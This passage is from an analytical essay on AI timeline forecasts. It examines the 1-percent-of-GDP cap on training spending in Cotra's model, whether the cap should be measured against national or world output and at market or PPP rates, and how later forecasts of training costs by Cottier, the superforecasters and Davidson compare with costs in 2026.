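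Spending in the model probably slows gradually as it approaches the ceiling. Epoch AI describes Cotra's spending as an exponential curve that flattens out, with GDP growth limiting it from around 2035. A sudden cut-off could not happen that early, because spending that doubled every two years would be only $32 billion in 2035, a tenth of the ceiling. The model's input is the doubling time "at start of period", which also suggests a gradual slowdown.

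One simple formula for a gradual slowdown sets spending to 1 ÷ (1/T + 1/C), where T is spending on the trend and C is the ceiling. Spending is almost exactly T when T is much smaller than C, and almost exactly C when T is much larger. This formula is an illustration, and Cotra's own curve seems to bend earlier.

| Year | 1 percent of US GDP | Doubling every 2 years, sharp cap | Doubling every 2 years, gradual cap | Doubling every 2.5 years, sharp cap |
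|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $243 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 2030 | $282 billion | $5.7 billion | $5.5 billion | $4 billion |
| 2035 | $327 billion | $32 billion | $29 billion | $16 billion |
| 2040 | $379 billion | $181 billion | $123 billion | $64 billion |
| 2045 | $440 billion | $440 billion | $308 billion | $256 billion |
| 2050 | $510 billion | $510 billion | $468 billion | $510 billion |

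A gradual cap lowers spending before spending reaches the ceiling. In 2040, spending under the gradual cap is a third lower than under the sharp one, and happens to be close to Cotra's $100 billion.

Which biological estimates the cap affects depends on when it binds. On the sharp path with a two-year doubling time, a dollar buys about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in 2042, so a run costing $406 billion performs about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. If better methods have halved the requirement every two to three years since 2025, that run is equivalent to 10³³ to 10³⁴ FLOP with the original methods. A developer could therefore have afforded the median requirement of the brain-lifetime, short-horizon and genome estimates by then, so the cap hardly affects them. It does delay when a developer could afford the requirements of the medium-horizon, long-horizon and evolution estimates, which together carry 60 percent of the weight.

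The dollars in these inputs differ a little from those in most later work because Cotra priced computation in 2020 at the rental price of a V100, then Nvidia's main data-centre chip, which was about $1 an hour. Renting costs about twice as much as owning, so 1 percent of GDP in rent corresponds to roughly half a percent in amortised cost. In her 2022 update, she recognised that big companies pay two to three times less than the rental price, that a newer chip did two to three times more computation per dollar, and that developers were keeping their chips busier. Her estimate of FLOP per dollar in 2025 rose more than ninefold, to 3.8 × 10¹⁸. At a halving time of 2.5 years, prices would take about eight years to fall that much. The cap stayed at 1 percent of GDP, but spending at the cap would now buy nine times as much computation. In the same update, Cotra moved her median for transformative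 AI from 2050 to 2040.

### Maximum or best guess

When a reader questioned the ceiling in an online discussion of the draft, Cotra replied that she felt quite uncertain and that there was room for a much more detailed projection based on what a firm would do. This would start with the extra output that a transformative model would create for the world, which follows from the definition of transformative AI. It would then assume what share of that output the developer could keep and how large the developer would be by then, and use these to work out how much a rational firm should invest. She had kept the ceiling as a share of national GDP partly because more precedents exist for that measure.

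The reader who suggested that companies might spend more than was rational also offered a rough argument for 1 percent. A large company has no army or welfare state to pay for, so it could put a much larger share of its resources into AI than a government can, but it has far fewer resources than a whole economy. The reader guessed that these two effects would roughly cancel. Cotra thought firms were more likely to spend too little than too much, because transformative AI could be unprecedentedly profitable while the capital available to any one firm is limited.

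Hadshar made the most direct objection to the 1 percent cap, in a personal assessment that was separate from the tournament comparison and that Hadshar called subjective. Hadshar agreed with Cotra that spending was unlikely to go above 1 percent of GDP, but saw that figure as an upper bound and would have set the median lower. Hadshar thought a national effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo was possible, but that governments might never get involved in that way. Hadshar also thought a company could reach 1 percent only if wealth became very concentrated, which might not happen.

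This matters because the model treats the ceiling as one fixed number. It varies the compute requirement, but every scenario that runs long enough ends with a developer spending 1 percent of GDP. If 1 percent is the most anyone would pay, the forecast assumes maximum spending in all of these scenarios and will tend to give dates that are too early. Cotra's description of the figure as the maximum level that spending could reach supports Hadshar's reading.

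Cotra's assumptions about company finances offer a way to check the point about concentration. A company worth $1 trillion in 2020 that only kept pace with the economy would be worth about $1.9 trillion in 2042. If it held a tenth of its value in cash and borrowed another 10 to 50 percent of its value, it could raise $390 billion to $1.2 trillion for the whole project. The final training run would use between a tenth and a half of that, or $39 billion to $580 billion, which is 0.1 to 1.4 percent of US GDP. The company could therefore fund a run at the one-percent cap without increasing its share of the economy, but only if it borrowed close to the limit and spent very little outside the final run. The middle of the range is nearer 0.4 percent, which favours Hadshar. However, Cotra expected the leading companies to outgrow the economy, and a company that doubled its share would double every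 figure in the range.

The stronger reply to Hadshar is that the forecast is about the year somebody trains a transformative model, and the developer about to do so may have better reasons to spend than any government had in 1942 or 1961. Hadshar doubted this too, and described a transparent incentive to build a transformative model as another upper bound. The disagreement is therefore about whether developers and lenders will be able to tell in advance that the next run will succeed. They probably will if smaller models already do much of the work that people do. If the ability appears only at full scale, a lender would have to put up hundreds of billions of dollars for an uncertain result, and the actual limit could be well below 1 percent.

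Hadshar's best guesses for spending earlier in the path were also lower than Cotra's, with the largest run costing $650 million in 2025 and spending doubling every 3 years. With those numbers, spending would not reach a cap of 1 percent of GDP until about 2054. Hadshar also assumed faster algorithmic progress, and the combined inputs gave a 53 percent probability that the computation would be affordable by 2050, slightly higher than Cotra's.

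## One percent of what: national GDP, world product, market prices or purchasing power

Cotra's ceiling is a share of the largest country's GDP. A commenter on *Draft report on AI timelines*, which she posted on LessWrong on 18 September 2020, suggested that a share of world output might be a better cap. The commenter expected companies to pay for the largest training runs, and thought that big multinationals might see themselves as global businesses more than American or British ones, with fortunes tied to the world economy. The commenter estimated that using world output would allow at most two or three more doublings of spending, which take four to six years if spending doubles every two years.

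The commenter also considered a more divided world, in which Alphabet might operate everywhere except China, where Baidu would dominate. The commenter thought the cap would still be about four times Cotra's.

Cotra replied that she had considered using a share of gross world product (GWP) and found she would then want a lower percentage. Companies were becoming more global, but she thought there would probably still be less coordination across the whole world than within something the size of a nation.

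### One percent in dollars

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes output forecasts for nearly every country. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) lists the IMF's October 2026 figures at market exchange rates, and the table adds the IMF's figures for the same year at purchasing-power parity (PPP).

| Base for the cap | Output in 2026 | 1 percent of it | Multiple of 1 percent of US GDP | Doublings above 1 percent of US GDP |
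|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese GDP, market rates | $21.5 trillion | $215 billion | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| US GDP | $32.6 trillion | $326 billion | 1 | 0 |
| Chinese GDP, PPP | $44.6 trillion | $446 billion | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| GWP, market rates | $128.0 trillion | $1.28 trillion | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| GWP, PPP | $224.3 trillion | $2.24 trillion | 6.9 | 2.8 |

The United States needs only one row because converting its output at PPP rates leaves it unchanged. PPP rates measure each country's prices relative to American ones, as WIFO's *GDP per capita at purchasing-power parity by economy* explains.

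The commenter's two to three doublings match the two GWP rows almost exactly, which show two doublings at market rates and nearly three at PPP. The fourfold estimate for a divided world is also consistent with the data, since the world without China produces 3.3 times US GDP at market rates and 5.5 times at PPP.

The four to six years measure how much longer spending could keep growing before it reached the higher cap. The forecast date for transformative AI would move by less, because chips and algorithms would keep improving even if spending stopped growing at the lower cap.

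### National or world output

Cotra's point about coordination is strong if governments are paying. A government can tax only its own economy, so a project that drew on world output would need a treaty with very wide membership. The G7 countries together produce $55.5 trillion at market rates, so 1 percent of their output is 1.7 times the US figure. According to Voronoi, the United States, China, Germany and Japan produce about half of the world's output. If all four joined one project, the cap would be about twice the American one, or about half of 1 percent of GWP, but the United States and China would have to cooperate on the technology they most compete over.

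The point is weaker if companies are paying, as they have done so far. Alphabet can sell advertising in a hundred countries and borrow from foreign investors without governments agreeing on a common budget. But a company's spending is limited by its own cash, revenue and credit, which neither national nor world output measures directly. Using GWP for companies amounts to guessing that the leading developer's resources will grow to match a fixed share of the world economy.

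Cotra's other reason for choosing GDP is that it has more reference points. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost 0.4 to 0.5 percent of US GDP in their peak years. The same share of today's US GDP is 0.10 to 0.13 percent of GWP at market rates. A cap of 1 percent of GWP would allow a single training run to cost 3.9 percent of US GDP, eight to ten times the share spent on either project in its peak year. A forecaster who applies the 1 percent to GWP instead of GDP can therefore no longer cite those two projects as precedents.

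Davidson's 2023 model uses about 1 percent of world output, a natural base because the model simulates how AI changes the whole world economy. But a percentage of world output needs a different justification, such as the profit a developer could expect from automating much of the world's work. Later models tie spending more closely to expected profit.

The choice between national and world output matters a great deal if the cap stays at 1 percent, but hardly at all if the forecaster uses a lower percentage for world output, as Cotra preferred. One percent of US GDP equals 0.26 percent of GWP at market rates and 0.15 percent at PPP, so switching to GWP at the matching percentage would have left her forecast almost unchanged. The two caps would diverge only if the American and world economies grew at different rates, and a gap of half a percentage point a year would separate them by about 10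 percent after twenty years.

A cap of 1 percent of GWP is also doubtful because of the amount of hardware it implies. If a long run uses up a quarter of its hardware's life, the developer would need about $5.1 trillion of hardware, equal to 16 percent of US GDP, for the amortised cost to reach 1 percent of GWP at market rates. For the cost to reach 1 percent of US GDP, it would need $1.3 trillion of hardware, which a group of very rich companies could conceivably buy over several years.

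### Which country is the largest

A forecaster who prefers national output still has to decide which country's economy is the largest. US output is 52 percent higher than China's at market rates, but China's is 36 percent higher at PPP. Jeffrey Frankel, an economist at Harvard, says China passed the United States at PPP in 2017, so it was already the largest economy on that basis when Cotra wrote her report.

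She evidently meant the United States, since her growth rate and her dollar figure for the cap both come from the American economy. But her spreadsheet has no input for currency conversion, so someone updating the model could reasonably use either country's GDP.

The mistake would be fairly small. Replacing 1 percent of US GDP with 1 percent of Chinese GDP at PPP raises the cap from $326 billion to $446 billion, a difference that spending would cover in less than a year if it doubled every two years. The choice between market prices and PPP matters more for a cap based on GWP, changing the limit by almost $1 trillion.

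### The case for market rates

Economists disagree about how to compare the size of economies, including when the aim is to measure economic power. Frankel (2026), in *Europe, the US, and China*, responds to a talk in which Paul Krugman used PPP to compare countries' economic power and concluded that China now has the world's largest economy. Frankel accepts PPP for comparing living standards, because people spend most of their income at local prices. For power abroad, such as the ability to impose sanctions or win a naval base on a Pacific island, he thinks the relevant measure is what a country's money can buy internationally.

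A training run is closer to the second case because a developer's largest expense is chips, which makers sell across borders at prices set in dollars. A Chinese company importing chips has to exchange yuan at the market rate, so 1 percent of Chinese GDP buys $215 billion of them. The PPP figure, $446 billion, is about twice what the company could buy. Similarly, if developers had to buy everything at world prices, spending up to a cap of 1 percent of GWP at PPP would take 1.75 percent of GWP at market rates.

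The IMF's practice gives some support for measuring training spending at market rates. According to its *Statistical Appendix* (2026), the IMF weights countries by PPP when it combines growth rates and other domestic data, but converts government budgets and international payments at market rates. A government that paid for a training run would enter it in its budget, and a company that imported the chips would add to its country's international payments. But the IMF designed this convention for combining countries' data, not for measuring how much computation anyone can afford.

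Krugman's main reason for using PPP, as Frankel quotes him, is that exchange rates are unstable. A country's share of the world economy should not jump because its currency rose or fell, and neither should a cap that a forecaster means to apply for decades. But PPP figures are unstable too, because they depend on price surveys that the World Bank coordinates every few years. Frankel reports that successive rounds from 2005 to 2021 cut China's measured output by 40 percent, then raised it by 21 percent, cut it by 16 percent and raised it by 5 percent. A cut of about 27 percent in China's figure would now make the United States the largest economy at PPP again.

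A simpler remedy for unstable exchange rates is to average them over several years. When the IMF combines countries' interest rates, it weights each country by its average GDP at market rates over the previous three years. A forecaster could calculate the cap in the same way and avoid most of the year-to-year movement without using PPP.

### The case for purchasing power

The argument for PPP is that some of what a training run needs is local, including construction labour, most of the electricity and engineers' work. These inputs are often cheaper in China than in the United States, so a Chinese developer's money buys more than the market exchange rate suggests.

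How much further depends on the share of the cost that goes to goods with a world price. Call that share w, measured at American prices, and suppose that local inputs are as much cheaper in China as the average good in the PPP basket, which means 2.07 times cheaper. The amount that 1 percent of Chinese GDP can buy, valued at American prices, is then

$215 billion ÷ (w + (1 − w) ÷ 2.07)

| Share of cost at world prices (w) | What 1 percent of Chinese GDP buys, at US prices |
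|---|---|
| 100% | $215 billion |
| 75% | $247 billion |
| 50% | $290 billion |
| 25% | $352 billion |
| 0% | $446 billion |

One percent of Chinese GDP would buy as much as 1 percent of US GDP only if local inputs made up about two-thirds of the cost. They probably make up much less, because electricity is the only clearly local part of a run's amortised cost. If the cap covered the whole project, the local share would rise, because staff pay is a large part of development cost. Even if half of the cost were local, 1 percent of Chinese GDP would buy about $290 billion worth of inputs, which is still less than 1 percent of US GDP.

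The average PPP rate may be too high or too low for these inputs. Construction labour could be more than 2.07 times cheaper in China, while the best AI researchers can move abroad and may earn close to an international wage. A better calculation would use separate prices for electricity, building work and salaries, but the cap would then not be a simple share of published GDP.

The case for using PPP is stronger for a country that makes its own chips. Its government could pay domestic firms in its own currency and press them to sell at close to production cost, instead of paying a foreign chipmaker's margin. This would be closer to the Manhattan Project, in which the US government paid for plants and bought most of what it needed at home. Domestic production matters most if trade restrictions keep a Chinese developer from buying foreign chips at any price.

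Low prices for haircuts and housing bring down the average in the PPP surveys, but they don't imply that domestic chips are cheap. If China's chips did less computation for the same money, or if its factories depended on imported machines, a dollar of Chinese output at PPP could buy less training than a dollar spent by an American company. The forecaster would do better to leave the cap at market rates and change P(t), the number of FLOP a dollar buys, to fit the chips the developer can get. Otherwise the cap would include a rough guess about chip prices, which the model already treats separately.

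Market exchange rates are the better choice for a single American or multinational developer that buys chips at world prices. Purchasing power parity (PPP) is a reasonable cross-check for a state that builds its own supply chain, and it raises the limit only modestly there. PPP is hardest to defend for gross world product, where it adds almost $1 trillion to the limit, mostly by assigning a higher value to output in countries that do not make advanced chips.

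### Real and nominal dollars

Cotra measured spending and GDP in 2020 dollars, which exclude later inflation. On her assumptions, 1 percent of US GDP is about $250 billion in 2026. The IMF's figure is $326 billion in nominal dollars, meaning at 2026 prices. Inflation since 2020 explains most of the difference.

Inflation does not affect a percentage cap as long as the cost of the run and the size of the economy are in dollars of the same year. Forecasters make mistakes when they take the cap from an old report and the cost from a recent news story. For example, a run that cost $250 billion in 2026 would appear to have reached Cotra's ceiling, but it would cost only 0.77 percent of GDP. If spending doubled every two years, it would reach 1 percent about nine months later.

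Chip prices also have to be in the same dollars as spending. If a forecaster multiplies spending in constant dollars by the FLOP that a dollar buys at current prices, the estimate for each year's training run will be too small by the amount of inflation since the base year. At 3 percent inflation, the error reaches a factor of 1.8 after twenty years, nearly as much as doubling the spending cap.

A cap based on GWP changes with exchange rates as well as inflation. According to Voronoi, GWP rose by roughly $20 trillion from 2023 to 2026, which raised a 1 percent cap by about $200 billion. Some of that increase is extra output and some is higher prices. A weaker dollar would also raise GWP, because other countries' output would convert into more dollars. A higher cap does not let a developer buy more if its costs rise by the same proportion.

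These choices also affect how fast the cap grows. Poorer countries count for more at PPP, so if they grow faster than rich ones, GWP grows faster at PPP than at market rates. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) therefore gives its main forecast twice, once with each set of weights. If a forecaster takes the level of GWP from one and its growth from the other, the cap will gradually diverge from both.

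### Growth that AI causes

Cotra's cap grows 3 percent a year whatever happens in AI, while Davidson's rises faster as AI speeds up the economy. Davidson's approach is more consistent, because a technology with as much impact as the Industrial Revolution ought to affect output before it is fully developed.

The effect is slow at moderate growth rates. If AI raised growth from 3 to 7 percent a year, the cap would be 21 percent higher after five years than it would otherwise have been, and 46 percent higher after ten. The faster growth would take 36 years to raise the cap as much as switching from US GDP to GWP at market rates would raise it immediately. Growth of 30 percent a year would more than triple the cap in five years. But an economy growing that fast probably already has AI that does a large part of human work, so the date the forecaster wanted to predict may already have passed.

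Where growth happens also affects the cap. If the United States grew 7 percent a year while other countries stayed at 3 percent, GWP at market rates would initially grow only about 4 percent a year. A cap tied to US GDP would then rise faster than one tied to GWP, although it would start much lower. The leading developers would probably gain more than the country as a whole, and neither cap reflects that.

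Spending on AI is itself part of GDP, so developers can raise the cap slightly by building more. If a company adds $100 billion to American output by constructing data centres, the 1 percent cap rises by $1 billion. Imported chips add nothing directly to national output, because statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP.

Real GDP can grow without giving anyone more money for chips. Suppose AI halves the price of half of everything the economy produces, and people buy twice as much of that half. Output measured at the old prices rises by 50 percent, and so does a spending cap set at 1 percent of real GDP. But people are spending the same number of dollars as before, and if chip prices haven't changed, 1 percent of those dollars buys the same number of chips.

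A model that raises the cap with real output must therefore also let chips become more expensive relative to everything else, by 50 percent in this example. Otherwise it overstates how much computation developers could afford. Chips could instead become cheaper relative to everything else if AI improved chip factories faster than the rest of the economy. The FLOP a developer could buy would then grow faster than real GDP, even with the spending cap unchanged.

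## 2022 to 2023: Forecasts of when training costs would reach the limit

Cotra built a spending path from company finances and put her ceiling at the end of it. Other forecasters soon began instead with the growth rate of training costs and calculated the year in which those costs would reach a limit. At the start of 2022 forecasters had not settled on which limit to use. A year later they were using 1 percent of US GDP as a standard limit, although nobody had produced new evidence for it.

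### A trend that outgrows the economy

Lohn and Musser (2022) asked in *AI and Compute* how long the computation used in the largest training runs could keep doubling every 3.4 months, the rate given in OpenAI's 2018 post of the same name. They wrote for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University. They priced computation at what Google charged customers to use its AI chips. At that price, training GPT-3 would have cost about $1.65 million if the chips had run at full speed throughout.

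The projection starts from the model that the trend line predicted for the end of 2021, rather than from GPT-3. That model would have needed about 280 times as much computation as GPT-3 and cost more than $450 million. If the price of computation doesn't change, the cost of the largest run then passes a series of landmarks.

| Landmark | Cost | Date the trend passes it |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
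| The search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| One year of Apollo, scaled to today's economy | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| US GDP | one year's output | June 2026 |

Cheaper computation would barely delay the date when training costs pass GDP. They would pass it in November 2026 if the FLOP that a dollar buys doubled every four years, and in May 2027 if it doubled every two years.

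One percent of GDP isn't among the landmarks, but the trend would have passed it in the summer of 2024, about 23 months before passing all of GDP. When costs grow that fast, the choice of limit hardly affects the date, so Lohn and Musser did not need to defend a particular percentage.

The Apollo figure of 2.2 percent of GDP a year looks like a mix-up, since that was the program's peak share of the federal budget. Its peak share of GDP was 0.4 percent, which would lower the landmark from $450 billion to about $80 billion, and the training-cost trend would pass it about eight months earlier.

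Lohn and Musser did not expect this spending to happen. They used the dates to argue that the trend had to break within two to three years, and perhaps already had. They were right about the break, and there was already a sign of it in their own numbers. On the trend line, a model would have used 20,000 petaFLOPS-days on the day OpenAI released GPT-3 (a petaFLOPS-day is about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP), but GPT-3 used only about 3,600, which put the largest published model about eight months behind the trend.

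### Cottier's dates for $233 billion

Cottier, who led the 2024 study of training costs, replaced the trend line with estimates for real systems. His January 2023 report for Epoch AI estimates the amortised cost of the final training run for each of 124 machine learning systems from 2009 to 2022. It assumes that developers replace chips after two years and get 35 percent of the chips' top speed.

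He priced the hardware in two ways. For all 124 systems, he used the general trend in the price-performance of graphics chips, which gave cost growth of 0.51 orders of magnitude a year. For 48 systems trained on Nvidia chips, he used the prices of the actual chips, which gave 0.44. His combined estimate was 0.49, with a 90 percent interval of 0.37 to 0.56. At that rate, costs about triple every year.

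Costs grew much more slowly for the largest systems. For 25 systems that took unusually large amounts of computation, costs had grown only 0.2 orders of magnitude a year since late 2015, doubling every 18 months. Much of the gap comes from AlphaGo Zero, an early outlier that flattens the slope. By Cottier's estimate it cost $1.5 million in 2017, and no published system cost more for about four years. Cottier pointed out that the two trends could not both continue for long, because ordinary systems would soon cost more than the largest ones, but he still thought the slower trend was the better guide to the long run.

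For the finishing line he took 1 percent of US GDP in 2021, or $233 billion, from Cotra. He described himself as "highly uncertain about the true limits to spending" and chose the figure because it seemed an important threshold for investment in AI. The date then follows from one line of arithmetic:

year reached = starting year + (log₁₀ of the limit − log₁₀ of the starting cost) ÷ growth in orders of magnitude a year

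The most expensive system in the data was Minerva, a Google language model from June 2022 with an estimated cost of $3.27 million. Costs had to rise by about 4.86 orders of magnitude from there to reach the $233 billion limit. At 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, they would reach it in 9.9 years, in 2032. At 0.2 a year, they would reach it in 24.3 years, in 2047.

Cottier did not believe either date because he thought that his method underestimated the cost of the largest runs and that growth would slow. He therefore made two more forecasts that started from a higher cost in 2025. One was his independent impression, and the other was his all-things-considered view, which gave more weight to Cotra's opinion.

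| Forecast | Starting cost | Growth, orders of magnitude a year | Year costs reach $233 billion | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All systems, extrapolated | $3.27 million in 2022 | 0.49 | 2032 | 2031–2036 |
| Large-scale systems, extrapolated | $3.27 million in 2022 | 0.2 | 2047 | 2035–2071 |
| Independent impression | $200 million in 2025 | 0.3 | 2036 | 2032–2065 |
| All things considered | $380 million in 2025 | 0.2 | 2040 | 2033–2062 |

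The 2040 date is close to 2042, the year in which Cotra's spending path reaches her cap if spending doubles every two years. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the 1 percent figure both sets the level that spending must reach in Cottier's forecast and gave him a reason to expect slower growth. He started from 0.39 orders of magnitude a year, a mixture of his two trends, and noticed that spending would then reach about $200 billion in 2035. He gave that a chance of more than 10 percent but not more than 50 percent, so he wanted a slower rate. His other reasons for a slower rate were Cotra's expectation of a two-year doubling time and Lohn and Musser's argument that spending could not approach GDP. He cut the rate by a quarter for his independent impression and by half for his all-things-considered view, and said he chose the size of the cuts by intuition.

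The interval of 2033 to 2062 is probably too wide for a 90 percent range, because each end depends on an unlikely combination of growth rate and starting cost. Cottier's simulation gave nonsensical dates when he entered the full distribution of growth rates, so he ran it separately with the lowest and highest rates and kept the extreme results. The late end combines the slowest growth with a starting cost of around $55 million, and the early end combines the fastest growth with a starting cost of around $1.5 billion.

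Cottier also kept the threshold at $233 billion instead of letting it grow with the economy, which makes little difference to the forecasts. If the threshold grew 3 percent a year, as in Cotra's model, the 2032 date would come a few months later, the 2040 date about a year later and the 2047 date about two years later.

An error in the starting cost shifts the forecast more when growth is slower. If the true cost was ten times the estimate, the forecast date is two years earlier at growth of 0.49 orders of magnitude a year and five years earlier at 0.2. Cottier's data contained an error of about that size because he could only count published systems. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 in 2022, at a cost he later estimated at about $40 million, but had not released it when his report came out. Starting the plain extrapolation from GPT-4 instead of Minerva moves the date from 2032 to 2030.

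### Cotra's second thoughts about 2025

Cottier's trend for all systems gives a largest training run of about $60 million at the start of 2025, less than a tenth of the $1 billion in Cotra's model. Cotra had become less confident of the $1 billion figure by August 2022, when she published *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*.

The downgrade mattered less because the same update raised Cotra's estimate of how much computation a dollar buys. In the 2020 report, $1 billion buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. At the updated price, the same computation costs about $105 million. Berg and Ho estimate that training Grok 3, the largest model known in early 2025, took about that much computation. Cotra's 2020 forecast of the computation in the largest run was therefore almost exactly right for 2025, since her overestimates of the price of computation and of developers' spending offset each other.

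### The tournament forecasts

The lowest spending forecasts of the period came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts on catastrophic risks. About thirty superforecasters forecast how much the computation for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Their median for 2024 was $35 million, and their medians for 2024 and 2050 imply that spending doubles every 8.4 years.

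Hadshar entered these forecasts into Cotra's spreadsheet, along with the superforecasters' views on chip prices and algorithmic progress, and left the cap at 1 percent of GDP. The cap then has no effect at all. Spending of $35 million that doubles every 8.4 years comes to

$35 million × 2^(75 ÷ 8.4) ≈ $17 billion

after 75 years, in 2100. One percent of US GDP would by then be about $2.2 trillion on Cotra's assumptions, or 130 times as much. Spending would not reach the cap until about 2190, and any cap above roughly 0.01 percent of GDP would give the same forecast for this century.

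| Inputs to Cotra's model | Affordable by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's best guesses | 8% | 46% | 78% | about 2050 |
| Superforecasters' medians | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Superforecasters' most aggressive values | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Superforecasters' most conservative values | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

Hadshar found that slower growth in spending accounted for more of the forty-year delay in the median than any other input. By 2050, spending in Cotra's model has reached the cap of about $510 billion, while spending on the tournament path has reached only $275 million, a gap of about 1,900-fold. The superforecasters also expected chip prices to fall more slowly than Cotra did, but this makes only an 8- or 9-fold difference in how much computation a dollar buys. They expected faster algorithmic progress, which brings the date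 forward, but her spreadsheet limits total algorithmic improvement, so this offsets little of the delay.

The participants' written arguments help explain such low numbers. Several pointed out that for years the largest published runs had cost around $10 million, with AlphaZero and Google's PaLM in the same range. Others mentioned cost-cutting at Meta and Google, or a shortage of text to train on. The low forecasts generally multiplied current costs by a modest factor, while the high ones started from company budgets or from megaprojects' shares of GDP.

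One team used the limit as a reason to expect low spending. It cited an AI Impacts post for the claim that the old trend would reach $200 billion in 2023 or 2024, more than the total budget of even the biggest companies, and concluded that the trend could not last. The figures match Carey's from 2018. But a $200 billion limit gives no reason to expect spending to stay near $10 million, because costs could have risen a thousandfold from there and still been far below the limit.

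A deeper problem with the combined forecast is that its parts come from people who disagree about AI. The superforecasters were predicting spending in the world they expected, and they did not expect transformative AI. Their median probability for it by 2070 was 3.75 percent, under a definition that required world output to grow more than 15 percent in a year. Cotra's model with the superforecasters' inputs gives about 35 percent by 2070. If a few more doublings of spending were enough to produce transformative AI, developers would probably see the returns coming and spend more than the superforecasters predicted. The 2090 median shows how sensitive Cotra's model is to spending, but nobody forecast it. Nobody forecast the $17 billion either, since the tournament question stopped at 2050 and Hadshar extended the growth rate to 2100.

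The same substitution has a similar effect in a model that doesn't use biology. In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar applied the tournament answers to a 2023 Epoch AI model that estimates the compute requirement from how language models improve with scale. The median year for transformative AI moved from 2036 to 2065 with the superforecasters' inputs and to 2052 with the experts'. Epoch AI's defaults start with a $61 million run in 2023 and increase spending by 34 to 91 percent a year, which would bring the largest run to $233 billion between about 2036 and 2051. The superforecasters' range was 6.4 to 11 percent a year. The experts' range went up to 19.5 percent. At that rate, spending would grow from their starting cost of $60 million to Cotra's cap in about 2080.

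The superforecasters' 2024 figure was already too low when they submitted it. Hadshar notes that, on Epoch AI's estimate at the time, GPT-4 had cost about $50 million to train in August 2022, two months before the tournament closed. The participants could not have known that, but superforecasters also underestimated AI progress on benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked 38 questions that have since resolved. It found that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to the AI progress that occurred on four benchmarks, and experts had given 24.6 percent. Across the resolved questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple extrapolation of existing trends. Astral Codex Ten puts the current range of opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s, which makes a median of 2090 look further off than Cotra's original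 2050.

### The forecasts against 2026 costs

Each of these forecasts implies a cost for the largest training run in the middle of 2026.

| Forecast | Year costs reach 1 percent of US GDP | Implied largest run, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trend line in Lohn and Musser | 2024 | about $26 trillion |
| Cotra 2020, doubling every two years | 2042 | $1.7 billion |
| Cottier, all things considered | 2040 | $760 million |
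| Cottier, all systems extrapolated | 2032 | $300 million |
| Superforecasters' medians | after 2100 | $40 million |
| Cottier, large-scale systems extrapolated | 2047 | $21 million |

The most expensive run on record in July 2026 had cost roughly $400 million, about ten times as much as GPT-4. Cotra's path was about four times too high for 2026, and the superforecasters' was ten times too low. Cottier's plain extrapolation came closest, but only because two errors cancelled. Its starting cost was about a tenth of what OpenAI had already spent on GPT-4, and its growth rate was too high. A tenfold rise in just under four years is about 0.26 orders of magnitude a year, which is between the 0.2 and 0.3 that Cottier chose by judgement. If costs kept growing at that rate from $400 million, they would reach his $233 billion in about 2037.

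## 2023 to 2026: From a fixed cap to an investment decision

Cottier and Hadshar took the 1 percent figure from Cotra. In June 2023 Davidson also arrived at 1 percent, but of world output, by multiplying two smaller assumptions. In 2025 Epoch AI published GATE, a model that calculates how much investment in AI would pay off.

### Two shares that multiply to 1 percent

Davidson splits spending on the largest training run into two parts:

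cost of the largest run = world spending on computation × share of the world's computation that the run uses

Each part has its own ceiling. World spending on computation can reach at most 10 percent of GWP. The *Takeoff speeds report*, the full document behind Davidson's published summary, derives this limit from wages, which take about 60 percent of GDP. If AI comes to do the work human brains do now, the world might spend a similar share of its output on renting chips. Davidson lowers this to 10 percent because running AI has other costs, and because the world may pay less for AI than it now pays in wages, for instance if a shortage of physical inputs holds back production.

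Davidson caps the largest training run at 10 percent of the computation the world's chips could do in a year. A developer could reach that cap by using 30 percent of all chips for four months. He calls this somewhat aggressive, but expects developers to have good economic reasons to pool so many chips.

If the world spent 10 percent of GWP on computation and 10 percent of that on one training run, the run would cost 1 percent of GWP. At the IMF's 2026 figures and market exchange rates, that would be $12.8 trillion a year on computation and $1.28 trillion on the run. The percentage matches Cotra's by coincidence, since this argument does not use the Manhattan Project or Apollo.

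An earlier draft seems to have had a higher cap. Just after giving the 10 percent ceiling on chip spending, Davidson asks "Why 30%?", and in a footnote multiplies 30 percent by 10 percent to get 3 percent of GWP for one run. Davidson acknowledges there that this is high compared with Cotra's cap, given as 0.25 percent of GWP, but argues that AI would by then be generating tens of trillions of dollars a year. The same 60 percent wage share can support either ceiling, so the cap depends mostly on how far Davidson chose to discount that share. If each of the two shares multiplied to get the cap could be three times higher or lower, the cap could be anywhere from 0.1 to 9 percent of GWP.

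The split is still useful because it connects the cost of a run to the number of chips in the world. If one run can use at most a tenth of the world's computation, a run at Cotra's cap of about $326 billion in 2026 requires the world to spend at least $3.3 trillion a year on computation, or 2.5 percent of GWP.

### How fast the shares grow

Davidson expects investment to speed up once governments, technology companies and militaries recognise what AI could be worth, a moment he calls "wake up". In his model, this happens when AI could readily automate 6 percent of tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. He thought that AI well short of human ability could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to world output, while companies were investing only tens of billions in it.

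After wake-up, Davidson expects chip production to be the limiting factor, because buyers will want more chips than factories can make. "World spending on computation" in the model therefore measures the number of chips, and leaves out any rise in their price caused by high demand. Unlike Cotra's cap, which limits how much a developer would spend, Davidson's mostly limits how many chips a developer could get. If buyers bid up prices, a run within Davidson's limit could cost well over 1 percent of GWP.

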